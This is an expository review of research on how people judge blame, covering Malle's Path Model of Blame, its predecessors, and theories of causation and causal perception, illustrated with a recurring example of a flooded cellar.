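# Perceived causation as a precondition for moral blame, in human judgement and in artificial agents

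## What do blame, causation, intention and foreseeability mean?

Blame is a negative moral judgement of an agent for something the agent did, caused or failed to prevent. The observer may keep it private or express it as a reproach. Psychologists study how people reach the judgement, and philosophers argue over when anyone deserves it. Lawyers have detailed rules for attributing a harm to a person, and computer scientists have written definitions of cause and blameworthiness that a program can calculate. Causation has a special role in all of these fields. Someone who blames a driver for a crash normally believes that the driver caused it, and then asks whether the driver meant to cause it or should have foreseen it. It is less clear whether causation really has to come first, and in what sense of "has to".

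Most of the definitions in this section use one example. Ada opens a valve at work to rinse a tank. The water should run into a drain in the yard, but the drain is blocked, so the water floods a neighbour's cellar and ruins the furniture. Ben, who was on duty, had left the drain blocked, and nobody had told Ada.

### Blame and its neighbours

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) sorts moral judgements by their object. People can affirm a norm (drains must stay clear), evaluate an event in the light of a norm, or evaluate an agent for their part in the event. Blame is the third kind. When the neighbour comes downstairs, sees the water and thinks "this is awful", the neighbour is evaluating an event, and would react the same way if a cloudburst had caused it. Blame starts when the neighbour's attention turns to somebody.

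Blame also seems to take more mental work than a simple good-or-bad reaction. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, puts the earliest good-or-bad reactions at 300 to 600 milliseconds and blame at about 1,600. The comparison is rough because the fast figures come from recordings of brain activity, and people who have to report consciously that something is bad also need about 1,600 milliseconds.

The neighbour may well be angry too, since anger often accompanies blame. But people can also be angry at the weather or a stubbed toe, and they can be angry with someone without knowing why. It would be odd, though, to tell Ben "you deserve blame for this, but I can't tell you why." According to Malle and colleagues, anyone who blames him must offer grounds, which they call warrant. These grounds are facts about Ben, such as what he caused, what he knew and what he could have done.

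Some philosophers reject such a sharp distinction between blame and emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) covers several emotional theories, including R. Jay Wallace's, on which blaming someone requires feeling something like resentment, indignation or guilt. George Sher objects that people blame Nero for the burning of Rome and feel nothing towards him. Defenders reply that such people only judge Nero blameworthy. Someone can make that judgement without having the emotional reaction. For example, a burglar can see that a partner did wrong and still admire the partner's skill. Most experiments measure the judgement, by asking how much blame someone deserves, so "blame" means the judgement from here on.

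Wrongness is harder to separate from blame. To call something wrong is to judge that an act, usually a deliberate one, breaks a norm. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large corpus of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour. Ada may deserve some blame for the flood if she ought to have checked the drain, even though there is nothing wrong with rinsing a tank.

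Experimental support for the distinction between wrongness and blame is decent but mixed. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review experiments by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which ratings of wrongness depended on what the agent wanted and believed, regardless of whether harm resulted. Ratings of blame and punishment depended on these too, but also rose with the actual harm. Other researchers found almost no difference between wrongness and blame. In one study that Malle cites, average ratings were the same whether the question used "wrong", "blame", "impermissible" or "unacceptable". Malle suspects that the method explains this result, because participants who judge a finished act on a rating scale may treat all these questions as the same. His explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test. Until then, a study that asked only about wrongness is weak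 evidence about blame.

Punishment goes further than either, because it imposes a loss or hardship. The neighbour could blame Ben without wanting him punished. In laboratory games where players can take money from someone who treated them unfairly, they take less if they can also send a note of disapproval. Some of the apparent desire to punish may therefore be a desire to express blame.

"Blame" can also be used without reproach, as in "I blame the drain." Chislenko, in *Causal Blame*, calls this causal blame, the bare attribution of an unfortunate event to a cause. People can be blamed in this sense too. An insurance assessor who says "I blame Ben" may mean only that the blockage caused the flood, and Chislenko argues that speakers themselves cannot always tell which kind of blame they have in mind. If participants in an experiment interpret "who is to blame for the flood?" as a question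 about causes, their answers will track causation almost automatically and reveal little about moral blame.

### The trouble with "responsibility"

Much of the older research was about responsibility instead, but the word has too many meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. The captain insists that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. A court finds him criminally responsible for negligence, and the narrator adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths. Hart distinguished four senses of the word: the duties of a role, causation, legal or moral liability, and the mental capacity to answer for one's conduct.

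The flood example shows four senses of "responsible". Ben was responsible for the drain that day, meaning that he had a duty to look after it. The blockage was responsible for the flood, meaning that it caused the flood. If a three-year-old had turned the valve, people would say that she was not responsible for her actions, meaning that she cannot yet understand norms and act on them, and so is not eligible for moral judgement. When the neighbour says "Ben is responsible", that usually just means that Ben is to blame.

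The ambiguity of "responsibility" has affected research data. Malle and colleagues point to two papers from 1981 with an author in common. In one, the researchers told participants that moral responsibility meant how much someone deserved blame. In the other, they explained blame as how far someone should be held morally responsible. The word also blurs the difference between causing something intentionally and deserving blame for it. If the cellar is on fire and Ada deliberately floods it to put the fire out, she is responsible for the flood in most senses, but hardly anyone would blame her.

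So this report uses the separate terms "cause", "obligation", "eligibility" and "blame". It uses "responsibility" only where a study asked participants about it, where philosophers use "moral responsibility" to mean being open to praise or blame, and in "degree of responsibility", a mathematically defined term in formal work on causation.

### Variations on the flood

English-speaking courts usually start looking for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this counterfactual test as the dominant one in both criminal and accident law. If Ada had left the valve shut, the cellar would have stayed dry, so her act is a but-for cause of the flood. Ben's failure to clear the drain is also a but-for cause, because clearing it would have kept the cellar dry too. The test does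 not rank one cause above the other.

If Cleo opens a second tank at the same moment as Ada, and each tank holds enough water to flood the cellar alone, neither act is a but-for cause. The cellar would still have flooded if only one of them had acted, yet it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the flood. This is called overdetermination, and courts hold both people liable if both were at fault. Now suppose that Cleo was only about to open her tank when the cellar flooded. The flood still did not depend on Ada, since Cleo would have caused one a minute later, but courts hold Ada liable and not Cleo. An actual cause, meaning whatever brought about a particular event, therefore need not be a but-for cause. The formal definitions of cause that computer scientists use grew out of attempts to fix the but-for test for such cases.

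Ben's case is difficult for a different reason. He failed to clear the drain, but so did every passer-by who could have cleared it, and the cellar would have stayed dry if any of them had. Anglo-American law mostly doesn't hold people liable for such omissions unless they have a special position, have undertaken to help, or created the danger. Ben's shift sets him apart from the passers-by, so a question that seemed to be only about causation already involves a fact about duty.

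In an intentional version of the case, Ada has a grudge, knows about the blockage and opens the valve so that the cellar will flood. Malle and colleagues describe the everyday concept of intentional action as having five parts, and Ada now meets all of them: she wants the flood, believes that opening the valve will produce it, intends to open it for that purpose, has the skill to do so and is aware of what she is doing. The water and the damage are the same as before. Giffin and Lombrozo describe a similar pair of cases in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*. Annette lights a fire in her yard to burn down the neighbour's house, and it does. Blane lights an identical fire to burn some brush, and it accidentally spreads to the house. They expect most people to find Annette more blameworthy, although the acts and the consequences match.

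In a case between malice and accident, Ada knows that the cellar will flood and has nothing against the neighbour, but she goes ahead because she wants a clean tank. The flood is now a foreseen side effect. It is unintended in the sense that it is not part of her aim, but observers may still call it intentional. In Joshua Knobe's experiments, which Kupfer and colleagues review, people called a harmful side effect intentional and a helpful one unintentional.

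A harm is foreseeable if the person could reasonably have foreseen it, even if she did not. If Ada opens the valve without looking at a red tag on it marked "drain blocked", the flood is foreseeable. If there is no tag and the blockage is hidden underground, the flood is not foreseeable, and most of the case for blaming her disappears, though she is still a but-for cause of it. Lawyers do not always separate foreseeability from causation. Besides the but-for test, they require a "proximate" cause, and one common interpretation of that term excludes harms the defendant could not have foreseen.

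Two further terms, obligation and capacity, fit Ben better than Ada. If Ben is at home sick and someone else has the shift, he has no obligation to clear the drain. If he is on duty but somebody has locked the yard and lost the key, he has the obligation but not the physical capacity. Capacity also has a mental side, foreseeability, because Ben cannot act on a blockage he had no way of knowing about. For the purposes of blame, a harm was preventable if the agent had both the obligation and the capacity to prevent it.

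### Three senses of "precondition"

"Causation is a precondition for blame" can be a claim about concepts, about mental processing or about who deserves blame. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

On the conceptual reading, blaming someone for an outcome implies believing they had a causal role in it. Chislenko defends this with ordinary examples. Nobody would understand a person who blamed a driver for a crash while denying that the driver had any causal connection to it. The claim covers only blame for outcomes, so if Ada opens the valve out of spite but the drain happens to clear and there is no flood, people can still blame her for trying to cause one. A counterexample would be someone who blames Ben for the flood itself, sincerely denies that he had any causal role in it, and still holds both views after thinking it over. How common such people are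 depends on what counts as a causal role. Chislenko includes enabling a disaster and merely failing to prevent it, so Ben has one. On a stricter view, where doing nothing causes nothing, blame without causation is common. But if a defender widens "causal role" every time a hard case appears, nothing could refute the claim.

On the processing reading, people decide about causation before they consider intention and the rest. This does not follow from the conceptual claim. Being a widow implies having had a spouse, yet one can learn that someone is a widow before hearing anything about the spouse. Malle and colleagues connect the two readings in their Path Model of Blame, in which observers who still have to find things out process the concepts in their conceptual order by default. They allow shortcuts when the information is already available, as when an observer hears that someone robbed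 the neighbour and learns about cause and intention at once.

That allowance limits what can count as contrary evidence. A fast judgement about an obvious robbery is consistent with the model. It would count against the model if people regularly asked about motives before they knew whether anyone had caused the flood. Stronger contrary evidence would be that dislike of Ben comes first and leads people to give him a larger causal role. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, call theories that predict this "blame-early", and theories on which blame follows the inferences about the agent's mind "blame-late". Both kinds of theory predict a quick sense that the flood is bad, so finding one would not decide between them. Researchers would have to detect a reaction to Ben himself before the causal judgement forms.

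On the normative reading, a person deserves blame for a harm only if they were a cause of it. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three standard conditions for moral responsibility: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. A survey can't refute the normative reading, because people might blame those who don't deserve it, but an argument could. Suppose Ada ignores the red tag on Monday and floods the cellar. Cleo ignores the same tag on Tuesday, but the blockage has washed away unnoticed and there is no flood. They were equally careless. Anyone who concludes that they deserve exactly the same blame is close to concluding that causing harm makes no difference to how much blame a person deserves. The usual reply is that both deserve blame for carelessness, but only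 Ada deserves blame for the flood. The dispute is then over whether blame for the flood adds anything to blame for the carelessness.

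## How does Malle's model get from a bad event to blame?

The Path Model of Blame is the most detailed attempt to answer the empirical question of whether people settle the cause of a harm before they consider motives. In 2012 Malle and colleagues called it a "step model", and they took most of the steps from older theories. They added a branch, after which observers look for different information depending on whether the harm was deliberate or accidental, and a claim about the order in which people look for information.

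### Debts to Heider, Shaver and Weiner

The idea that blame has several criteria, applied in sequence, goes back at least to the psychologist Fritz Heider. Alicke (2000) lists Heider's levels from 1958, in order, as association, commission, foreseeability, intentionality and mitigating circumstances. In the flood case, Ada's employer is associated with the flood, and Ada causes it by opening the valve (commission). The remaining levels concern what she could foresee, what she meant to do and what might excuse her. Later theorists kept the idea of a sequence, which Fincham and Shultz reduced in 1981 to two claims, that blaming someone entails finding them causally involved and that punishing someone entails blaming them.

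Kelly Shaver's 1985 theory separated responsibility from blame. An observer first judges how responsible someone is from their causal contribution, awareness of the consequences, intent, freedom from coercion and understanding that the act was wrong. Only then does the observer consider justifications and excuses, and blame the person if these fail. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, finds this puzzling. "I didn't mean to" is an excuse, so it can cancel blame and leave responsibility at full strength, even though intent is one of the factors that determine responsibility. Guglielmo also sees no evidence that people always withhold blame until they have weighed the excuses. That doesn't refute Shaver, who was describing how people ought to assign blame. Malle and his co-authors, however, wanted to describe how people actually assign it, and they also removed the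 ambiguous responsibility step.

In Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory, people hold someone responsible for an outcome if its cause was under that person's control. If a student fails a test for lack of study, people hold the student responsible, but not if the cause was low aptitude. Malle and colleagues object with an example in which Jesse mentions at a party that his 80-year-old father is in perfect health, and Gina, whose own 80-year-old father has just died, becomes very sad. Jesse controlled the remark and the remark caused the sadness, so he seems to be responsible for it under Weiner's theory. Malle and colleagues expect that most people would not blame him, since he knew nothing about Gina's father and could not have prevented her sadness.

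Malle and colleagues propose asking whether the agent could have prevented the outcome, instead of whether the agent controlled its cause. They present this as an amendment in the spirit of Weiner's theory. It gives a sensible answer for Ada when the blockage is hidden underground, because she has complete control over the valve but no way of knowing that she needs to prevent a flood. Guglielmo also objects that control cannot distinguish murder from manslaughter, because both killers could have acted differently. Control does explain judgements of accidents well, and the Path Model in effect keeps a version of it for those.

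### Down the two branches

The neighbour comes downstairs and finds water over the furniture. On the Path Model, blame starts when an observer detects that an event like this has violated a norm. Detecting a violation requires very little of the observer. People with psychopathy, who barely respond to other people's distress, and patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose emotions are blunted, can still tell moral violations from breaches of convention. How much the observer still has to find out depends on what they saw. Someone who finds a scratch on a car door doesn't yet know whether anyone was involved, while someone who watches a person scratch it does.

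Next the neighbour has to establish that an agent caused the event. If the water came from a cloudburst, the process stops because there is nobody to blame. If it came from Ada's tank, the neighbour goes on to ask whether she did it on purpose, even if her contribution was small. Malle and colleagues treat agent causality as a yes-or-no matter in most situations, but as a matter of degree when several people or forces contribute to the outcome.

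To be blamed, an agent who caused the harm must also be morally eligible. Malle and colleagues take this to mean that the norm applies to the agent, given their role or identity, and that the agent can understand norms, remember them and adjust their behaviour to fit. In their 2012 chapter, they say that a one-year-old fails this condition and a five-year-old meets it. A 12-year-old murderer is one of their intermediate cases.

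In Malle's model, the causality step includes a judgement about whether the agent is eligible for blame. If a cat knocks the valve open, it causes the flood just as Ada did, so a lack of causation can't explain why a neighbour doesn't blame the cat. The model's claim is that people first judge whether an *eligible* agent caused the event. An experiment in which people withhold blame from animals or infants would therefore support the eligibility condition, but it wouldn't test whether blame requires causation.

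The model branches when the observer judges whether the harm was intentional. Many earlier theorists held that people blame deliberate harm more than accidental harm. Malle and colleagues say their own contribution is the claim that this judgement also changes what the observer looks for next.

If the neighbour decides that Ada flooded the cellar on purpose, the next question is why. The blame is severe if she acted on a grudge against the neighbour, but minimal if she was putting out a fire, because that reason justifies the act. The 2012 chapter compares a schoolboy who hurts another boy to defend his sister from a bully with one who does it to start a fight. Children can explain actions by reasons from about age three, but they learn only gradually, between five and nine, which reasons count as justifications.

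If the neighbour decides that the flood was an accident, Ada's reasons for rinsing the tank drop out of consideration. The neighbour asks whether she should have prevented the flood and then whether she could have. With the red tag in plain view the answer to both is yes, and she gets blame even though she meant no harm. The same two questions apply to Ben, who let the drain stay blocked. (How far such an omission counts as causing the flood is a separate problem.)

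Malle and colleagues expect people to consider obligation before capacity because obligation takes less effort to check. One telephone call can establish whether Ben was on duty, but finding out whether he could have cleared the drain requires knowing about keys, tools and what he had noticed. If he had no duty, there is no point in collecting that information. They admit that obligation can also depend on capacity, since someone who happens to know of a danger may acquire a duty to act.

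There is little evidence for the obligation step, since most experimenters use stories in which the duty is obvious. One exception is Hamilton's 1986 work, in which people higher up a hierarchy received more blame for the outcomes they were supposed to prevent. There is more evidence on capacity. In a 1997 experiment by Creyer and Gürhan, people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to the seat belt the driver could have put on.

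The model has no third branch for the case where Ada knows that the cellar will flood but only wants a clean tank. If an observer considers the flood intentional, they will look for her reason, and a clean tank is a poor reason for letting the cellar flood. If they consider it unintentional, they will find that she had both the duty and the ability to prevent it. The observer will blame her a lot either way, so the classification affects only which facts they look for before doing so.

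### What happens at each step

Malle and colleagues add a second layer, which describes the mental work done at every step. They say researchers could refute this layer separately from the first. At each step, a concept becomes active, the observer acquires information relevant to it, and the observer then sets its value. At the causality step, for example, once the neighbour wonders whether somebody caused the flood, they can get information by asking around, remembering that the firm rinses its tanks on Fridays, seeing water run out of the yard, or imagining what would have happened with the valve shut. In the model, none of this has to be slow or conscious.

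Once the neighbour's subjective probability that an agent caused the event passes some threshold short of certainty, the neighbour accepts that the agent caused it. That activates the next concept, intentionality, which has its own threshold. Malle and colleagues give no figure for these thresholds and don't assume that they stay fixed. They speculate that a happy mood might lower the amount of evidence a person demands, that being upset might sharpen the search for a culprit, and that admiring someone might lead an observer to assume that person's reasons were good.

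There is a little evidence on one part of it. Malle's laboratory reports on its web page, Brown University's *Moral Psychology*, that it induced emotions, especially anger, in six studies and found no effect of unrelated anger on judgements of blame. Those results apply to people who are already angry about something else, whereas the neighbour is angry about the flood itself.

Observers can often skip much of this work, and Malle and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, the observer already has some of the information. If the neighbour saw Ada open the valve, he needs to consider only the later concepts. The description of an event can also provide several answers. "He forgot his wife's birthday" implies both that the lapse was unintentional and that he had an obligation, and people who hear that a dog bit a child in the park look for the owner. Sometimes one new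 fact provides all the answers at once. Someone who sees a woman's badly injured finger and then learns that somebody tried to steal her diamond ring has an agent, an intention and an unjustified reason.

In the remaining shortcut, which is the troubling one, observers may arrive with values already set because they think a colleague is reckless or a rival group always means harm. Malle and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw rape as a sexual act rather than an act of violence assigned more of the causation to the victim. Prejudice can therefore affect judgements in the Path Model without changing the order of its steps.

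Because of these shortcuts, the order is only a default. The concepts form a fixed hierarchy, since it makes no sense to ask whether a cloudburst was intentional, or for what reason someone slipped on the ice, but observers don't have to work through them one at a time. Malle and colleagues use the shortcuts to explain why some moral judgements look like pure intuition. The stories used to study intuition usually make the agent, the intention and the lack of any justification obvious from the first line, so participants have almost nothing left to work out.

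That explanation is reasonable, but it means speed can't be used to test the model. Researchers instead have to control what people know at each moment and predict what they will want to know next.

### Why a blamer must be able to give grounds

Preset values would do less damage if observers had to defend their conclusions, and Malle and his co-authors think that they generally do. They trace this demand for warrant to the harm that blame can do. Publicly blaming someone means criticising and perhaps devaluing them, so communities have norms about when it is acceptable. By contrast, people who call an act wrong do not need to give grounds and can say that it just is. Most of the grounds that people accept for blame correspond to a step of the model. In one example that Malle and colleagues collected, a speaker blames a police department because its officers "could have nipped this in the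 bud", which is a claim about capacity.

The model also holds that warrant affects private blame. Anyone who may have to justify a reproach needs to collect the relevant facts and remember them. Other people can check those facts, so the blamer has a motive to get them right before speaking. If Ben asks, "How was I supposed to know?" and the neighbour has no answer, the neighbour looks foolish. The later article *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* gives this social pressure a larger role in the theory. Blaming can harm the critic and the community as well as the accused, and communities limit that harm by setting standards of evidence.

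In *Moral Cognition and its Basis in Social Cognition and Social Regulation*, Voiklis and Malle add another threshold at this point. Even if the neighbour judges that Ben is to blame, she will probably reproach him only if the warrant is strong enough, and she may still keep quiet for fear of retaliation. Voiklis and Malle also report experiments in which participants judged how appropriate various levels of criticism were for mild and severe offences. Participants objected to harsh criticism of mild offences but were more tolerant of overly gentle criticism. Voiklis and Malle concede that a group may demand fair blame for its own members but not for outsiders it dislikes.

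There is some evidence that people can give grounds for blame when asked. In a study that Malle and colleagues cite, participants who thought aloud had no trouble explaining why one of two agents deserved more blame. But people can find good grounds for a conclusion they reached in some other way. The theory needs evidence that expecting to give grounds changes how people reach the judgement. When Voiklis and Malle wrote, nobody had tested directly whether a demand for warrant makes people process information about blame more fully.

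Warrant also concerns only the person being blamed. Ben might accept every fact in the neighbour's complaint but still resent it if it came from a manager who had left the same drain blocked the week before. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* (2025) notes that research on when blame is appropriate, including Malle's, has focused relatively little on the blamer.

### Tests of the order

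Older studies had shown that the model's components matter for blame. In a 1996 study, participants recalled a time when someone had harmed them. They tended to blame the person more if the harm was severe, intentional or unjustified. Such results don't show whether people consider these factors in a particular order.

Guglielmo and Malle (2017), in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*, tested the order itself in three studies. They told participants about a bad event, left out most of the details and looked at what participants wanted to know. In the information-offer version, participants accepted or declined offers of particular kinds of information, such as the cause or intentionality. The researchers balanced the order of the offers so that no kind had an advantage. In the information-search version, participants could ask any question they liked, without hints,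 and the researchers sorted the questions into categories afterwards.

The two methods make up for each other's weaknesses. Offers allow precise timing, but they restrict people to the model's categories. Open questions are harder to score, but participants could have asked about the agent's character or past record if they cared about those.

Both versions gave broadly the predicted pattern. People who knew only that something bad had happened mostly asked who or what caused it. People who knew an agent had caused it mostly asked whether it was intentional, and those who knew it was intentional asked about reasons. With the offers, people were also fastest to accept the kind of information the model placed next. The pattern held even when they had only two seconds to accept or decline. That leaves little time to work out a strategy, so the order seems to come to people fairly naturally.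 According to Brown University, a second mental task meant to use up attention does not disrupt this kind of processing either.

The model fit least well for accidents. Malle and colleagues report that people who learned that a harm was unintentional often asked whether the agent could have prevented it, but they also asked for background details and whether somebody else had played a causal part. The last kind of question suggests that people reconsider the cause when the first suspect turns out to be less blameworthy than expected, rather than settling it once and moving on. If Ada flooded the cellar by accident, for example, it is natural to ask who left the drain blocked.

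These studies are good evidence about what people look for when they want to assign blame but lack facts. They may be weaker evidence that causation comes first, because participants were gathering information to determine who or what was to blame. If they took "blame" to mean only causation, some of their initial interest in causation came from the task.

The first step is also hard to get wrong. Someone who has heard only that a cellar has flooded can't sensibly ask whether a person meant to do it, because they don't yet know that a person caused it. Asking about cause first here follows from what the concepts mean, so people would probably do it even if their private judgements formed in a quite different order. The later steps are more informative. Someone who knows that Ada flooded the cellar deliberately could ask how much damage there was, or whether she has done it before, but people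 mostly ask for her reasons.

The design also excludes the situation in which a rival order is most likely. Participants start with an event and no culprit, so they have nobody to dislike, whereas in ordinary life the neighbour may have been quarrelling with Ada for years. And people may weigh facts in a different order from the one in which they request them. Malle and colleagues accept this last point, and suggest tracking eye movements to see whether the order holds when people aren't requesting facts.

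Monroe and Malle tested whether people reach blame for intentional and accidental harm by separate paths, in a study published in 2017 and summarised by Malle and colleagues in 2014. Participants read or heard a sentence such as "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to describe an accident, and judged how much blame Eric deserved. They then got another piece of information and could revise their judgement. Sometimes it concerned whether Eric could have prevented the injury, which is a question on the accidental path they were already following. Sometimes it gave Eric's reason for breaking her arm, which meant that he had done it on purpose. If the paths are separate, people who learn his reason have to change their answer about intentionality and switch paths, which should take time. Both students and members of the wider community were slower to revise their judgements when they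 had to switch. They were still quick, and Malle puts the time for an updated blame judgement at about 2.5 seconds.

Monroe and Malle ran a follow-up to test whether the delay was just surprise. They made switches far more common than non-switches, so that participants should have come to expect them, and the delay remained. This addresses surprise about the kind of trial, but it is less clear that it addresses the extra time needed to correct a belief about a particular story. Learning that Eric acted on purpose contradicts what the participant had just assumed, while learning that he could have been more careful only adds to it. A fairer comparison would contradict some other assumption, such as how badly Monica was hurt, without changing whether Eric seems to have acted intentionally.

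Even taken at face value, the switching experiments support the division into two paths but don't test whether people judge cause before intention. Eric has broken the arm in every version, so participants already know who caused the injury when the timing starts.

### Loosening the sequence

Spellman's reply to the 2014 article, *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, proposes that blame may be part of a dynamic process in which later steps feed back into earlier ones, and which depends on causal reasoning and on thoughts about what might have happened instead. This fits quite well with the questions people asked about accidents, where they went back to look for other causes. Malle and colleagues had themselves written that information, evaluation, emotion and judgement probably build up in repeated cycles, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They need to defend only the claim that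 people who start out knowing nothing about an event consider its cause first.

In the 2021 version of the theory, Malle suggests that people form an initial blame value from how bad the event seems and how serious the broken norm is, then adjust it using information about cause, reasons and preventability. If this value only measures how much blame an agent could receive once one is identified, the causal judgement still comes before blame, as in the original theory. If it is already blame of somebody, some blame comes before the causal judgement, and the model is much closer to rival theories in which blame comes early. The first reading fits better with the rest of the theory, in which early evaluations concern events, not people. The two readings make different predictions when a suspect is present from the start, but the search experiments begin without one and so cannot distinguish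 between them.

In their 2026 review, Kupfer and colleagues instead relax the later steps about intention and reasons. They argue that people use information about mental states when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and otherwise give it little weight. A neighbour who mainly wants somebody to replace the furniture might not care what Ada was thinking, but would still have to find out whose tank the water came from.

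## How do people decide that an agent caused a harm?

The neighbour in the flood case has to work out whose tank the water came from, but someone who watches one person shove another down a flight of stairs seems to see directly that the shove caused the fall. Psychologists call this immediate impression causal perception. Most judgements of cause also need some reasoning, and theories of that reasoning differ on the cases where blame is hardest to judge, such as omissions and harms with several contributors.

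### Seeing one thing make another move

The psychologist Albert Michotte demonstrated causal perception in a 1946 book. In his best-known display, a black square slides towards a stationary red square and stops when it touches it. The red square immediately moves off in the same direction at the same speed. Observers report seeing the black square knock the red one away, which Michotte called the launching effect. If the black square keeps moving after contact and the two travel together, observers see it push or carry the red one. Michotte called this entraining.

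The impression of launching appears to come from the visual system rather than from reasoning about what was seen. White (2025) reviews the evidence in *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*. For example, people adapt to repeated launches only at the place on the retina where the launches appeared. By about six months, infants respond differently to launches than to similar displays that give no impression of causation. According to Guglielmo, infants of that age also tend to dislike those who cause harm, and at eight months they prefer agents who mean to help. This sequence resembles the Path Model, in which cause comes before intention, but adults needn't use the two abilities in the order that children acquire them.

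Michotte's methods were loose by modern standards. In many of his experiments, the only observers were Michotte and two colleagues. White repeated 14 of the experiments, some with extensions, using rating scales and 100 students who knew nothing about the research. Some of Michotte's findings held up, some did so only in part, and others did not, including those on what happens when the red square pauses before moving. The launching effect is well established, but the conditions that produce it are less certain than textbooks suggest.

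The impression is also physically inaccurate. When two objects collide, they exert equal forces on each other, so it is just as true that the red square stops the black one. Hardly anyone sees it that way. Observers see one object acting and the other being acted on, a distinction they also need to blame somebody.

### From moving shapes to moral judgements

*Moral Kinematics* (Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin, 2012) added a victim to displays of this kind. Students watched animations of a planet where fireballs kill cones but do not hurt cylinders. Every clip ended with a cone touching a fireball and dying because of something a cylinder did. The students judged which of two cylinders had acted worse.

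In the first experiment, 22 students compared eight clips in pairs. They judged it worse to move the cone into the fireball than to move the fireball into the cone in 57 per cent of the relevant comparisons, and worse to set a still object in motion than to divert one already moving in 59 per cent. Both results are reliable but close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Differences of degree had larger effects in the second experiment, where 16 students compared 15 pairs of clips. They condemned the cylinder that travelled further before contact in 86 per cent of choices, the one that used more force in 76 per cent and the one that stayed in contact for longer in 92 per cent.

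A third experiment gave 120 students written dilemmas in which someone sacrifices one subordinate to save five. The students again thought it worse to act on the victim than on the threat, but the actor's job mattered more. When one of the two actors was an army officer, students judged the officer's decision less bad than the other actor's 86 per cent of the time, whatever the physical details.

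Iliev and colleagues interpret motion and contact as signs of physical causation. On their account, a cylinder that adds more motion to the event seems more of a cause, and therefore worse. But the students never rated causation, and they judged which action was worse rather than how much blame the cylinder deserved. That difference may matter, because *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics* reports that in Cushman's experiments an agent's causal role affected judgments of blame and punishment in particular.

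In 2018, Julian De Freitas and George Alvarez came closer to isolating the causal impression. They showed people an ambiguous car collision that injured someone, and added small visual details that created an illusion of causation. People's moral judgements of the event changed with the illusion, as expected if perceived causation feeds into moral judgement.

There is another explanation for the cylinders. A cylinder that climbs a hill to push a cone into a fireball puts more force into the event, but it also seems to want the cone dead. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue that people infer what the agent wanted and what causal role its action played, and base their moral judgement on these inferences rather than directly on visual features. In an early draft, they write the agent's utility as U = R − C, the reward from the result minus the cost of the action. A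 rational agent acts only if the reward is worth the cost, so an observer can estimate from the total effort how much the agent wanted the harm.

In their second experiment, effort and causal role together predicted moral ratings better than either did alone, and effort alone did much better than causal role alone. A rival model that used only eight visual features, such as distance and contact, predicted the ratings about equally well, so the experiment doesn't settle whether people infer mental states or react to what they see. These displays also make it hard to separate the effect of causal role from that of effort, because most changes that make an agent look like more of a cause also make it look more determined.

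### Transmitted force or a difference made

Psychologists have two main kinds of theory about what people count as a cause. According to process theories, a cause passes something physical, such as force or momentum, to its effect, as a moving black square seems to do when it hits a red one. According to dependence theories, a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, or would have been less likely. The but-for test is the simplest theory of this kind.

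The two families of theory give the same answer for most collisions, but different answers for Ben, who left the drain blocked. On a strict process theory he is not a cause of the flood, because nothing passes from him to the cellar, but on a dependence theory he is, because his failure was a but-for cause. Overdetermination reverses the verdicts. When Ada and Cleo both empty their tanks, both are causes on a process theory, because water from each reaches the furniture, but neither is a cause on the but-for test.

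In one clip from Iliev's second experiment, a cone bounces off a stationary cylinder and lands in the fireball. In another, the cylinder moves out of the way of an oncoming cone, which then hits the fireball. The cylinder that moves aside never touches the cone, yet 81 per cent of the students judged its behaviour worse. This is difficult to explain if people condemn only those who transmit a force to the victim. However, the students may have been reacting to motive, because moving aside looks deliberate and standing still doesn't.

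### Simulating what would have happened

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues published a dependence theory in 2021, the counterfactual simulation model, that gives a number instead. Suppose that billiard ball A hits ball B, and B rolls through a gate. To decide how far A caused this, the model keeps everything that happened before the collision, removes A and runs the scene forward to see where B would have gone. Observers can't predict B's path exactly, so the model repeats the run many times with small random disturbances to B's motion. The strength of the causal judgement is the proportion of runs in which the outcome changes:

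cause(A) = P(outcome would have been different | what was observed, A removed)

If B was heading well wide of the gate and misses it in 95 of 100 runs without A, A scores 0.95. If B was already heading for the middle of the gate and misses in only 5 runs, A scores 0.05. The collision could involve the same force in both cases, so the model distinguishes cases that a process theory would treat alike. Ada's score is calculated the same way. If heavy rain would have flooded the cellar anyway in 30 of 100 imagined afternoons, she scores 0.7.

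This calculation alone still fails for overdetermination, because the flood would happen without Ada when Cleo's tank is open too. The full model therefore also includes how the outcome came about. If Ada had opened her valve a little differently, the water would have come in differently, so she had some influence on the flood.

In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) raise a problem for relying on the details of how an outcome happened. They describe a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot an armed man, and any one of the wounds would have killed him. If one marksman had not fired, the man would have died in a slightly different way, but people who ask who caused a death usually care that the person died, not exactly how.

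### When several people contribute

Lagnado and colleagues prefer to ask how far each person was from making the difference. A person is pivotal if the outcome would have changed had that person acted otherwise. None of the marksmen was pivotal, but any of them would have been if the other two had held their fire. For N, the smallest number of such changes needed to make someone pivotal, the person's pivotality is 1/(N + 1). Each marksman therefore scores 1/3. (Computer scientists use the same formula to define degree of responsibility.)

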